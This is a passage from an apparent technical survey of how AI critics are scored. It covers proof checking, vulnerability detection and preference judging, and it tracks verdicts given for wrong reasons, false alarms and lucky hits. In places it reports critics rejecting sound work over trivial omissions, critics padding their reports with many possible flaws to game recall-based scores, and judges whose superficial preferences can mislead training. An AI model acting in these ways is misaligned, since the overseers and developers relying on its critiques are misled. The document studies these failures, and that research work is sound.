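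*VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested critics that look for physical impossibilities in generated video. A match can be whole or partial, but the scorer can use each stated flaw and each reference flaw only once, so a single broad complaint can't cover several flaws. Studies of preference judges also use one-to-one matching. The paper's system accounted for 228 of 304 recorded flaws, against 222 for a single prompt to the same model. But recall alone doesn't show which of the two made fewer false claims, and a critic that flagged everything would get full recall.

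Long lists of flaws can be accurate. *PRISM* (2026) sorts the flaws listed by AI peer reviewers into valid and hallucinated ones. The Reviewer2 system listed an exceptionally large number of valid flaws, and only about 3.6% of its claims were hallucinated, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer. All the hallucinated flaws were minor.

The schemes reward different behaviour:

| Scheme | What counts as a match | Other stated flaws | What the score rewards |
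|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | The author says the critique covers the planted flaw | Authors judge their validity separately | Finding the planted flaw, with false claims visible in a second figure |
| McAleese and colleagues | Raters score inclusion of the bug from 1 to 7 | Raters score invented bugs and nitpicks separately | Coverage and accuracy, as separate ratings |
| Recchia and colleagues | Both explanations mention the same errors | The prompt gives no clear rule | Agreeing with one expert's record |
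| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | A comment explains the planted error | No penalty | Covering many possible errors |
| Xu and colleagues | Whole or partial match, each flaw used once | No penalty | Covering many separate errors |
| Barkallah and colleagues, referees' list | Same concrete essence | Count against precision | Finding the referees' errors and little else |

A single run of Barkallah and colleagues' method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77 on the referees' list. A direct prompt to the same model had nearly the same precision (0.76) but a recall of only 0.54. There are 24 errors in total, so the difference in recall is about three errors.

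Precision also has a weakness, since it depends on a complete reference list. If critic F had also pointed out a real slip that the expert overlooked, its true precision would be 40%, but the benchmark would still report 20%. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat precision on the 100 corrected papers as a lower bound, since those papers' authors disclosed only the errors they knew about. They treat the referees' list as complete, which is more plausible for proofs that two or three mathematicians have read closely, but hard to guarantee. Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the summary's author whether each critique was valid, whether or not it matched the planted flaw. This credits unexpected discoveries, but the grader then has to decide whether a new claim is true, the harder task that a reference flaw was meant to avoid.

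## Proof checking: verdict scores against reason-checked scores

VerifierBench labels proof errors as fatal or recoverable and gives each critique both a verdict-only and a reason-checked score. Comparing the two scores shows how much of a critic's detection rate comes from critiques whose explanations experts would not fully accept.

Kong and colleagues built the benchmark from 888 model-written proofs in advanced mathematics. Each critic gets the problem and the proof, but no reference solution, and returns an assessment and a list of errors. The experts who labelled the proofs could consult model-written assessments but were told not to trust them. If these assessments influenced the labels anyway, the benchmark will make the critics' reasons look better than they are.

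### Partial credit for wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues call the verdict-only score "Rough" and the reason-checked one "Meta-Verification". For the second, a grader model compares the critique with the experts' comments and assigns one of four levels. For a proof with a fatal error, they work like this:

| Level | What the critic did | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Found the fatal error and every recoverable error before it, with no important false claims | 1 |
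| Basic match | Found the fatal error, but missed a recoverable one or added a few minor false claims | 0.75 |
| Poor match | Rejected the proof, but missed the fatal error or made serious or numerous false claims | 0.5 |
| Wrong polarity | Accepted the proof | 0 |

The proof about the circle from the section on locating errors has a fixable sign error in step 5 and a fatal gap in step 9. A critic that explains both gets full credit. One that explains only the gap gets 0.75, and one that explains only the sign error gets 0.5. A critic that rejects the proof over an imaginary error in step 2 also gets 0.5.

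None of the levels is a pass mark. According to the paper's appendix, benchmark scoring uses these credits, so a critic could reject every flawed proof for an invented reason and still get 50%. A critique can also lose credit for being incomplete, even if everything in it is true. A critic that accepts a sound proof gets full credit whatever its reasons.

### Detection rates under the two scores

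The table shows the share of flawed proofs that each of the four critics rejected, then the same rate with their reasons taken into account. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the reason-checked rates are averages of the credits above.

| Critic | Verdict-only | Reason-checked | Credit lost on correct rejections | Poor matches among correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
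| GPT-5.5-xhigh (OpenAI) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% | 0–50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% | 0–42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% | 0–40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% | 0–15% |

The fall averages 12.3 points across all the models tested. Because the scoring gives partial credit, the fourth column is not the share of correct rejections with a wrong reason. GPT-5.5-xhigh would lose 25% of its credit if every correct rejection were a basic match, which identifies the fatal error. It would lose about the same if half were exact matches and half were poor ones. The published rates don't distinguish these cases, but they show that at least half of its correct rejections had the main reason right.

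These models are no longer the newest. A different benchmark with the same name, *VerifierBench* (2026), includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but it tests how well models write programs that check the work of AI agents, not how well they check proofs.

### How much false alarms explain

The correction for spurious rejections, *d* = (*R* − *F*)/(1 − *F*), shows whether one could predict the reason-checked scores without reading the critiques.

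GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 flawed proofs and rejected 95 sound ones. Given its detection rate of 73.3%, the benchmark must contain about 420 flawed proofs and 468 sound ones, which puts its false alarm rate at about 20%. The estimate is then

$$d = \frac{0.733 - 0.203}{1 - 0.203} \approx 0.66.$$

The same calculation gives 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.2:

| Critic | Predicted by the correction | Reason-checked rate |
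|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 66% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 50.8% |

The prediction is close for Claude Opus 4.8, too high for GPT-5.5-xhigh and slightly too low for GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, the correction removes about 7 of the 18 points by which the rate fell. False alarms explain only about half of that, or 3 to 4 points, because each one still earns half credit.

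The rest of the drop may have occurred because GPT-5.5-xhigh often found the fatal error but missed a smaller one or reported one that didn't exist. Another possible cause is that it made spurious rejections more often on flawed proofs than on sound ones, which would make the correction's estimate too high. Partial credit may also explain why GPT-5.2 scored higher than predicted, since even its wrong reasons earned some points.

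Kong and colleagues' classification of the false alarms suggests how a strong critic comes to reject a proof for the wrong reason. In 94 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 95 false alarms, the critic was too strict, treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. One critic rejected a sound argument about stability for using a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. The same complaint about a flawed proof would have led to a correct verdict.

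A critic that rarely rejects sound proofs can still lose credit when its reasons are checked. On a subset of 91 proofs at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99.5% of the sound ones. If its false alarm rate is similarly low on the whole benchmark, correcting for false alarms would barely change its verdict score of 49.0%, but its reason-checked score is about 10 points lower.

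### Which critic comes first

GPT-5.5-xhigh clearly leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro on verdict scores, by 2.7 points, but trails it by 0.7 points on reason-checked scores. The 0.7-point difference is too small to tell which model is better at explaining errors.

Counting false alarms changes the ranking much more. On the 91-proof subset, GPT-5.5-xhigh has the highest reason-checked detection rate of 11 critics, at 63.7%, but accepts only 53.3% of the sound proofs. It ranks eighth on Balanced F1, which combines the two rates, with 58.0. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 ranks first with 68.1. The acceptance rates are consistent with a subset that has only 23 sound proofs, so these rankings are approximate. On the full benchmark, the best reason-checked Balanced F1 is 65.1.

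How little credit a critic loses on correct rejections is a poor measure of its quality. Claude Opus 4.8 loses the least of the four critics in the table, but it accepts 62% of the flawed proofs. A lenient critic gives few wrong reasons partly because it rejects few proofs, and the errors it does notice may be the obvious ones, which are also the easiest to explain. GPT-5.5-xhigh earns 20 more points of reason-checked credit per 100 flawed proofs than Claude Opus 4.8 does. Whether that advantage is worthwhile depends on how much harm its false alarms do.

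The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B was extremely lenient. It rejected only 17 sound proofs, compared with 95 for GPT-5.5-xhigh, but accepted 251 flawed ones, compared with 112. The errors both critics missed most often were unjustified logical leaps, in which a proof asserts an important intermediate result without adequate support. These made up 46% of the errors GPT-5.5-xhigh missed and 40% of those the smaller model missed. A leap is harder to notice than a false equation because every statement in the proof may still be true.

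Models that write better proofs also tend to be better at rejecting flawed ones for the right reasons. In the subset, the rank correlation between the two abilities is 0.78. But the better provers also tended to reject sound proofs more often, so the correlation between proof writing and Balanced F1 is only 0.21.

### Checking a proof in small pieces

A critic may miss a logical leap in a long proof because it has to keep track of exactly what the earlier steps established. Pseudo-Formalization, the method that Barkallah and colleagues tested on the referees' list of errors, makes this easier by dividing the proof into parts:

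1. A model rewrites the proof as self-contained modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language.
2. The model checks each module separately, taking the results it relies on as correct.
3. Another call to the model turns the objections into a final list of errors, leaving out those too minor for the purpose.
4. The system can repeat the process several times and pool the errors from all the runs.

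In one solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which does not follow, since the set could contain 2 and −3. The critic found the invalid step when the earlier result was stated as a premise next to the lemma's argument.

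The rewriting step can also introduce wrong reasons. If the model changes the argument while dividing it up, the critic may find a real error in the new version that isn't in the original. Barkallah and colleagues therefore added an optional loop in which a model compares the two versions and repairs any differences.

Pseudo-Formalization and a direct prompt were both tested on the 200 model-written proofs in Hard2Verify, the benchmark with step-level labels. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight pooled runs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong per proof. Its advantage was less consistent when whole proofs were scored only as right or wrong. It caught more of the flawed proofs but was not always more precise.

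Research papers were much harder. On the 100 corrected papers, both methods missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors even after eight runs. This was despite a lenient test, in which a reported error only had to match the location of a known one. Pseudo-Formalization found more of the known errors than the direct prompt did and made fewer unmatched claims.

The researchers used the stronger GPT-5.5 on the 16 proofs with referees' reports, where the reason also has to match the report. Pooling several runs raised the recall of Pseudo-Formalization from 0.66 to 0.71, or about one more error out of 24. It hardly changed the recall of the direct prompt, so the model seems to miss the same errors each time it reads the whole proof. Only three of the 16 proofs are sound, too few to estimate a useful false alarm rate.

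### Capping the false alarm rate

OSVerify, the system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), splits the critic into a proposer and a validator. The proposer suggests many possible errors, looking at the whole solution and at successively smaller parts of it. The validator then classifies each proposed error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects a solution if the validator is confident enough that at least one error is serious.

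This design assumes, as Saunders and colleagues did for written critiques, that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues tested this assumption with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs. They measured how well the model's scores separated bad cases from good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors.

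They then compared methods by setting each one's rejection threshold to catch as many flawed solutions as possible while rejecting no more than 5% of the sound ones. The set sizes come from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

| Detection rate with at most 5% false alarms | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed / sound solutions | 58 / 50 | 163 / 37 | 59 / 35 |
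| One judgment of the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

The zeros mean that a single judgment raised too many false alarms, so staying under the cap required accepting every solution. The other figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds on the same sound solutions they used for the test. Each set has so few sound solutions that a 5% cap allows only one or two mistaken rejections.

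These scores count only verdicts, but the cap on false alarms limits how many wrong reasons the correction for luck would predict. With a false alarm rate of at most 5%, OSVerify's 58.0% on the research-level set gives a *d* of at least 0.56, so few of its rejections would be spurious if spurious rejections are no more common on flawed solutions than on sound ones. VerifierBench gives reason to doubt that assumption, at least for some critics.

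For the use that Nie and colleagues had in mind, the reasons matter less anyway. They want a filter that discards most bad solutions before experts read the rest. If a share *p* of the solutions is sound, the number that experts must read for each sound one that gets through is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-R)}{p\,(1-F)}.$$

When critiques are used only to filter solutions, a wrong reason does no harm if the verdict is right, because nobody needs to read the explanation for a discarded solution. If 5% of solutions are sound and the false alarm rate is 5%, raising the detection rate from 35.9% to 58.0% cuts the number of accepted solutions for each sound one among them from 13.8 to 9.4.

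The explanation also matters when someone has to repair the proof. With stronger models, OSVerify reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints on major mathematical problems and found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after corrections. In a separate paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, OSVerify reported a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. These cases show that OSVerify can find real errors in difficult mathematics, but they don't measure how many of its reports are false.

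### Planted errors and authors' corrections

Several newer tests also ask critics to find a known error, but their makers disagree about where the errors should come from. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) has people plant errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This lets the researchers control the type and severity of each error, and test whether a critic both finds it and deducts a suitable number of marks. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants 357 errors, some of them mathematical, in 30 preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. It also runs the reviewers on copies without the planted errors, to measure their false alarm rate as well as their detection rate.

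*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, argues that planted errors can be unnatural. Its test, MathErrataBench, mostly uses corrections that authors made in later versions of their papers. It has 717 known issues in 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis. Almost a third are overclaims, where a paper states more than it has shown. A critic has to locate each issue, rate its severity and explain it.

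Extra reports do not lower the score on MathErrataBench. GPT-6 Astra files about 15 per paper, and the other models file 2 to 7. The papers average 3.6 known issues each, so most of GPT-6 Astra's reports are probably either false claims or real errors that the authors never corrected.

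## Vulnerability reports that name the wrong bug

Software vulnerabilities allow a test that is rarely possible with proofs, because the same code exists in a flawed and a repaired version. When developers fix a publicly known vulnerability, they usually leave a description of its cause and a patch that shows which lines they changed. Researchers can take the reference flaw from these records and give a critic the code from before and after the patch. A critic that can recognize the vulnerability should reject the unpatched code for the documented cause and accept the patched code. The two versions often differ by only a few lines, so length and style don't help much in telling them apart.

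### Blaming the wrong function call

Lu and colleagues used this design to test ten models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected the vulnerable and patched versions of the code for 114 vulnerabilities in real projects, for a total of 228 samples. Each model assessed every sample with two prompts. The basic prompt contained the code and related parts of the program. In the guided prompt, the researchers also named a category of weakness and asked whether the code had a flaw of that kind.

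OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the reference description of each flaw from public records, patches and developers' discussions. Two of the researchers worked out the causes of 100 vulnerabilities without seeing the drafts, and agreed with GPT-5 on all 100. People decided the causes of the other 14, where the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 also graded the critics' explanations by comparing the cause each critic gave with the reference. An explanation failed if it gave a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable, function or check, left out an essential link, or was too generic. Mistakes elsewhere in the explanation were allowed as long as the cause was right.

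The paper's opening example comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not one of the ten models. Claude reviewed a function that describes a network connection in text. The bug is a call to `strncpy`, which copies an address and can read past the end of the memory that holds it. Claude correctly flagged the function as vulnerable, but it identified the bug as a later call to `sprintf`, which writes text without checking that it fits. It called the faulty `strncpy` call "good practice".

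Programmers learn to distrust `sprintf` and to prefer `strncpy`, which takes a length limit. Claude may have judged the two functions by their reputations. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) show that this can happen. They added a safe call to a function with a bad reputation, such as `strcat`, to code whose flaws they knew. Across three prompts and 36 trials, GPT-4 lost 3 correct verdicts and 14 correct explanations.

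One of their programs prepares a user's text for display on a web page. It reserves four bytes for each character but writes five for every ampersand, so a string of ampersands overflows the reserved memory. After the researchers added a harmless `strcat`, GPT-4 called the program unsafe because of the `strcat`. When they added `strncat`, the version with a length limit, GPT-4 called the vulnerable program safe.

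### What the 30% includes

In Lu and colleagues' main result, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) came with an explanation that did not match the reference. The rate was 34.6% under the basic prompt (406 of 1,172) and 26.1% under the guided one (319 of 1,222). Naming the category of flaw rules out some wrong reasons in advance, but it helped more with some categories than others. The share of all critiques with a mismatched explanation fell from 72.5% to 52.0% for null pointer errors, in which a program uses a memory address that points to nothing, but stayed at 55.8% for integer overflows.

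Some of the 2,394 correct verdicts are "not vulnerable" verdicts on patched code. Each prompt produced 1,140 critiques of vulnerable code, so at most 1,140 of its correct verdicts can be "vulnerable", and both prompts have more correct verdicts than that. At least 32 of the correct verdicts under the basic prompt and 82 under the guided one must therefore be "not vulnerable". The real numbers are probably much higher, since these minimums assume that the critics judged every vulnerable sample correctly.

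Someone reading a vulnerability report wants to know how often a correct "vulnerable" verdict names the wrong bug. Acceptances don't name a bug, so including them may make this rate look too low. How much too low depends on the detection rate. If all 725 mismatches came from "vulnerable" verdicts, the rate would be:

| Average detection rate | Correct "vulnerable" verdicts | Share with a wrong reason |
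|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,280 | 32% |
| 80% | 1,824 | 40% |
| 60% | 1,368 | 53% |

The same calculation for Grok-4 gives a narrower range. Under the basic prompt, it got 128 of 228 verdicts right, and 39 of these (30.5%) had a mismatched explanation. Its F1 score was around 60–65%, which implies roughly 75 to 93 correct "vulnerable" verdicts. If all 39 mismatches were among them, between 42% and 52% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts had a mismatched explanation.

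These estimates could be too high. GPT-5 graded every critique, including those that accepted the code, so some of the 725 mismatches may be acceptances with a poor explanation rather than reports that name the wrong bug. The published totals don't separate the two.

The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is clearer because both of its rates cover only vulnerable code. Under the basic prompt, it rejected more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. At least seven in eight of its correct rejections, or at least 81 critiques, therefore had a wrong reason. These make up about a fifth of the 406 mismatches from all ten models.

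The verdicts were also poor. The ten models together were right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, since half of the samples were vulnerable. Newer models do much better, but on the SBVUL benchmark even they scored lower when their reasons counted.

### Scoring the patched code

A benchmark with patched code needs a rule for a critic that still objects after the fix. Lu and colleagues' scoring is strict for vulnerable code and lenient for patched code:

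| Code | Verdict | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | "Vulnerable" | Match | Detection |
| Vulnerable | "Vulnerable" | Mismatch | Miss |
| Vulnerable | "Not vulnerable" | Ignored | Miss |
| Patched | "Not vulnerable" | Ignored | Correct acceptance |
| Patched | "Vulnerable" | Mismatch | False alarm |
| Patched | "Vulnerable" | Match | Correct acceptance |

In the last row, critics earn credit despite a wrong verdict if they recognise the fix, or if they raise a different concern without claiming that the old flaw is still there. Patched code may contain other bugs, so a different concern isn't necessarily a mistake. This rule made little difference, since the published totals imply that only 45 of the 2,166 wrong verdicts, on vulnerable and patched code together, had a matching explanation.

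Under this scoring, the F1 of the strongest models, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, fell from around 60–65% to 29–50%.

A paired test is harder to pass by accepting code without reading it, because the model must give a matching explanation for each version of the same code. None of the ten models did this for as many as 30% of the pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that when a model correctly identifies a vulnerability, it fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. This doesn't follow, because the failed pairs include those where the model never identified the vulnerability. Suppose a model explains the vulnerable version correctly in 40% of pairs and both versions correctly in 28%. It passes fewer than 30% of the pairs, but it understands the patch in 70% of the pairs where it understood the vulnerability.

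Critics often identify the patch in code that they wrongly flag as vulnerable. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines the explanations for patched functions on which DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 disagreed. V3 missed the patch in 6 of its 16 false alarms, and R1 missed it in 2 of 21. In the other 19, R1 identified the patch but wrongly judged it insufficient. In 6 of those 19, R1 had reached the right answer and then reversed it.

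### Rewriting the code around the bug

A critic may explain a bug correctly because it recognises familiar-looking code. Lu and colleagues tested this on 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection for testing tools that look for security flaws. They removed giveaways, such as comments that marked the flaw, and then rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They left the lines that caused the flaw untouched, checked that each program still compiled, and had two people confirm that its meaning was the same.

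The average reason-checked F1 halved under the basic prompt, from 53.5% to 26.8%, and fell from 62.0% to 47.5% under the guided prompt. Some strong models lost the most. Under the basic prompt, Grok-4 dropped from 69% to 24%, while the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B dropped from 89% to 72%. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved, and only under the guided prompt, from 51% to 58%. The researchers found that it had explicitly recognised the inserted changes.

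The flaw had not changed, so the critics must have relied partly on the surrounding code. They may also have seen the original programs in training, since Juliet is public. The F1 scores don't show how many critics changed their verdict and how many kept the right verdict but switched to a wrong reason. In Ullah and colleagues' trials with `strcat`, most of the loss in accuracy was in the reasons rather than the verdicts.

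### How the explanations fail

To find out what goes wrong, Lu and colleagues read 400 explanations, half of them mismatches, and sorted the errors into 12 types in four groups:

| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Focus | Examining code that has nothing to do with the vulnerability |
| Understanding the code | Misreading how data moves, which paths the program can take, what happens inside a function, or how functions interact |
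| Logic | Ignoring contrary evidence, mistaking a superficial feature for the cause, assuming something false, or contradicting itself |
| Invention and padding | Inventing variables or calls, building far-fetched attacks, or filling the report with generic remarks |

GPT-5 then applied these categories to all 2,846 mismatches. Misunderstood code and faulty logic were the most common problems for every model. A frequent error was ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing check that makes the code safe. Invented code was less common, so a filter that only checked that the named functions exist would miss most of these errors. For example, a report that wrongly attributes the vulnerability to a `sprintf` call would pass because the call exists.

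The errors often occurred together. A critic might misread which path a program takes, then use that mistake as evidence for a false cause.

About three-quarters of the 2,846 mismatches came with a wrong verdict, so the counts mainly describe critics that got both parts wrong. The mix could differ for critics that reached the right verdict.

### From written answers to the Lucky Hit Rate

Ullah and colleagues had already scored reasons separately from verdicts in 2023. Their framework, SecLLMHolmes, contained 228 pieces of code: 48 written by hand, 30 from real projects and 150 altered versions. Experts wrote a reference explanation of about 100 words for each piece, including patched code, so the researchers could check a critic's reasons for accepting code as well as for rejecting it.

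The critic's explanation then had to agree with the reference on at least two of three measures: word overlap, similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, and GPT-4's judgment. The first two measure similarity, so an explanation that used the right terms in a false claim could pass.

Among correct verdicts that come with an explanation, the Correct Reasoning Rate is the share whose explanation is correct. Under one prompt, a coding model based on Google's PaLM 2 gave 24 correct verdicts and explained 15 of them, 14 correctly. Its rate is 93%, although only 58% of all its correct verdicts had a correct explanation.

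Li and colleagues made this kind of grading easier to scale with CORRECT, a framework published in 2025. They took the reference flaws from public records and patches instead of having experts write them, and used GPT-4o as the grader. This let them assemble 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, and they tested 13 models on 400 of those pairs. CORRECT also counts a "vulnerable" verdict with the wrong reason as a miss, as Lu and colleagues later did.

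Li and colleagues argue that some wrong reasons come from missing information. In one example, a function joins pieces of a message and records the total length in a variable that can't count past 65,535. A longer message makes the count start again from zero, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. GPT-4o correctly flagged the function as vulnerable, but its reason was that each piece might be shorter than the 12 characters the function reads. The pieces are always long enough, but nothing in the code GPT-4o was given guaranteed this.

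CORRECT therefore gives critics related functions and definitions. Its prompt also describes the true category of weakness and marks the lines connected with the vulnerability, which makes the task easier than an ordinary code review. DeepSeek-R1 had the best result: in 37% of pairs, it both found the right cause in the vulnerable version and accepted the patched one.

*VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used CORRECT's scoring to test a critic that consults lessons from past vulnerabilities. One lesson is that a program must check that a security certificate belongs to the server it meant to contact. On PrimeVul, an established set of vulnerable functions, this critic found 37.7% of the vulnerabilities for the right reason. It got both versions right in 17.2% of pairs, compared with about 13% for the best earlier method.

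#### Lucky hits

*DREA* gives the most direct measure of wrong reasons, because it includes only vulnerable functions that the critic rejected:

$$\text{Lucky Hit Rate} = \frac{\text{correct "vulnerable" verdicts with a wrong reason}}{\text{all correct "vulnerable" verdicts}}.$$

The paper tests three models on 100 pairs of vulnerable and patched Python functions. Each model worked first with the function alone and then as part of an agent that could search the rest of the project. The grader, GPT-4.1, checked the type of vulnerability, the code involved, the root cause and how an attacker could exploit it. The "predicted" column applies the earlier correction for luck, (*R* − *F*)/(1 − *F*), to the detection rate *R* and the false alarm rate *F*.

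| Critic | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Found for the right reason | Predicted | Lucky Hit Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Function only** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 32% | 23% | 10% | 41% |
| GLM-4.7 | 54% | 43% | 29% | 19% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 25% | 31% | 23% | 26% |
| **With project search** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 45% | 36% | 64% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 59% | 38% | 32% | 34% | 46% |
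| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 28% | 36% | 35% | 32% |

DeepSeek's detection rate doubled when it could search the project, but most of the gain came from correct verdicts with wrong reasons. DeepSeek rejected 41 more vulnerable functions but gave the right reason for only 13 more. The researchers suggest that the extra vulnerabilities were harder to explain. All three models still correctly explained more vulnerabilities when they could search.

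The correction for luck performs badly here, with errors in both directions. Without project search, it underestimates how often each model found the flaw. The formula treats every false alarm as baseless, but with paired code, a false alarm can be a complaint that was right before the patch. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 40 of 100 vulnerable functions, makes no other complaints, and repeats 20 of these complaints after the patch. The formula estimates that the critic found 25% of the flaws, when the critic found 40%.

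For DeepSeek with project search, the formula's estimate of 64% is far above the 36% found by grading. If the grading is right, DeepSeek made baseless complaints much more often about vulnerable functions than about patched ones.

Paired verdicts don't remove lucky hits either. With project search, DeepSeek judged both versions correctly in 42 pairs, but it gave the right reason for only 36 vulnerable functions, so at least 6 of the 42 pairs include a lucky hit.

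The wrong explanations often gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the vulnerability was. This is a safe guess for a critic that suspects a problem but can't identify it, because many programs handle input from users. But it does little to help a developer fix a missing permission check. One function in the benchmark checks whether a user may publish drafts in general, but not whether they may publish the draft they selected. A developer told to validate the input could add a check on its format and still let users publish other people's drafts.

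### When the critic reports another flaw

CORRECT and *DREA* treat additional or alternative complaints differently. The function that miscounts the length of long messages shows where their rules diverge:

| Version | Critic's complaint | CORRECT, lenient mode | *DREA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | The length count overflows | Right reason | Right reason |
| Vulnerable | A piece may be too short | Wrong reason | Wrong reason |
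| Vulnerable | Both complaints | Right reason | No explicit rule |
| Patched | A piece may be too short | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| Patched | The length count still overflows | False alarm | False alarm |

Under both schemes, a critic fails if it reports only a different flaw in the vulnerable version, even a plausible one. *DREA* states this rule, so a report counted as a lucky hit can describe a real bug that the public record doesn't mention. CORRECT accepts a list of complaints if the true cause is among them. Li and colleagues reason that a critic without the full program can't be expected to rule out every other problem. But accepting such lists, like any scoring based on recall alone, rewards critics for listing many possible flaws.

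CORRECT's lenient mode has a similar weakness with patched code. It would never record a false alarm for a critic that always objects to something irrelevant, because the critic never mentions the flaw that the patch fixed. The strict mode tells the critic to ignore the irrelevant complaint and look again, up to four times. If the critic then reports the old flaw, the result counts as a false alarm. The first repeat changed about 10% of the results that had counted as "not vulnerable".

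Lu and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for the root cause in a separate field, which encourages the critic to give a single explanation. A report with `sprintf` in that field would fail even if it mentioned the `strncpy` call elsewhere.

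## Judges that prefer the right answer for the wrong reason

A patch shows which lines of a program were wrong, but a person's preference between two chatbot replies doesn't show the reason for it. Both replies may be acceptable, and the person may prefer one for its accuracy, detail or tone. Critics that compare two answers, usually called judges, are still widely used, partly because developers train chatbots on the judges' preferences. A verdict-only score measures whether a judge chose the same answer as people did.

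A judge's reason for its choice, whether it faults the loser or praises the winner, can be true without being why the answer is better. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply sympathises and offers comforting advice in a bulleted list. The other explains what the amygdala does and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the first reply, but only because a list is easier to scan than a paragraph. The reference explanation is that the first reply shows empathy, while the second is clinical and insensitive.

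Everything this judge wrote is true, unlike critic B's claim that 96 − 20 is 86. But if the bullet points were in the cold reply instead of the kind one, the same judge might well prefer the cold reply, and a chatbot trained on the judge's preferences could learn to write lists instead of comforting people.

### Spurious correctness

Lai and colleagues measured how often this happens on three sets of preference data. The most informative set is HelpSteer3, in which several people compared each pair of answers and wrote down their reasons. Gemini 3 Pro merged these comments into one reference explanation per pair. It then graded the judge by picking out the decisive factors in the reference and checking whether the judge had explicitly named them.

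Out of *N* pairs, let *C* be the number in which the judge chose the answer that people preferred, and *G* the number of those in which its explanation also passed. Spurious Correctness is the share of right choices whose explanation fails:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{C-G}{C}.$$

This has the same form as the Lucky Hit Rate for vulnerability reports. The Fidelity Score is a reason-checked score, the share of all pairs in which both the choice and the explanation are right:

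$$\text{F-Score} = \frac{G}{N}.$$

It equals the judge's accuracy multiplied by (1 − S-Corr).

A judge that guesses between the two answers whenever it misses the real reason should guess right as often as wrong. At accuracy *a*, lucky guesses would then make up (1 − *a*)/*a* of its right choices. The last column of the table gives this figure for HelpSteer3, for comparison with the actual results.

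| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious Correctness | Fidelity Score | Lucky share if errors are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 29.5% | 54.0% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% | 28% |

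RRM-32B was trained specifically to judge answers, while Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model less than half its size. They chose the right answer almost equally often, but when they did, RRM-32B's explanation failed 59% of the time and Qwen3-14B's failed 40% of the time. The gap was similar on the other two datasets, where their accuracies were also nearly equal. The difference also mattered in practice, since a chatbot trained with RRM-32B as its judge got worse while one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

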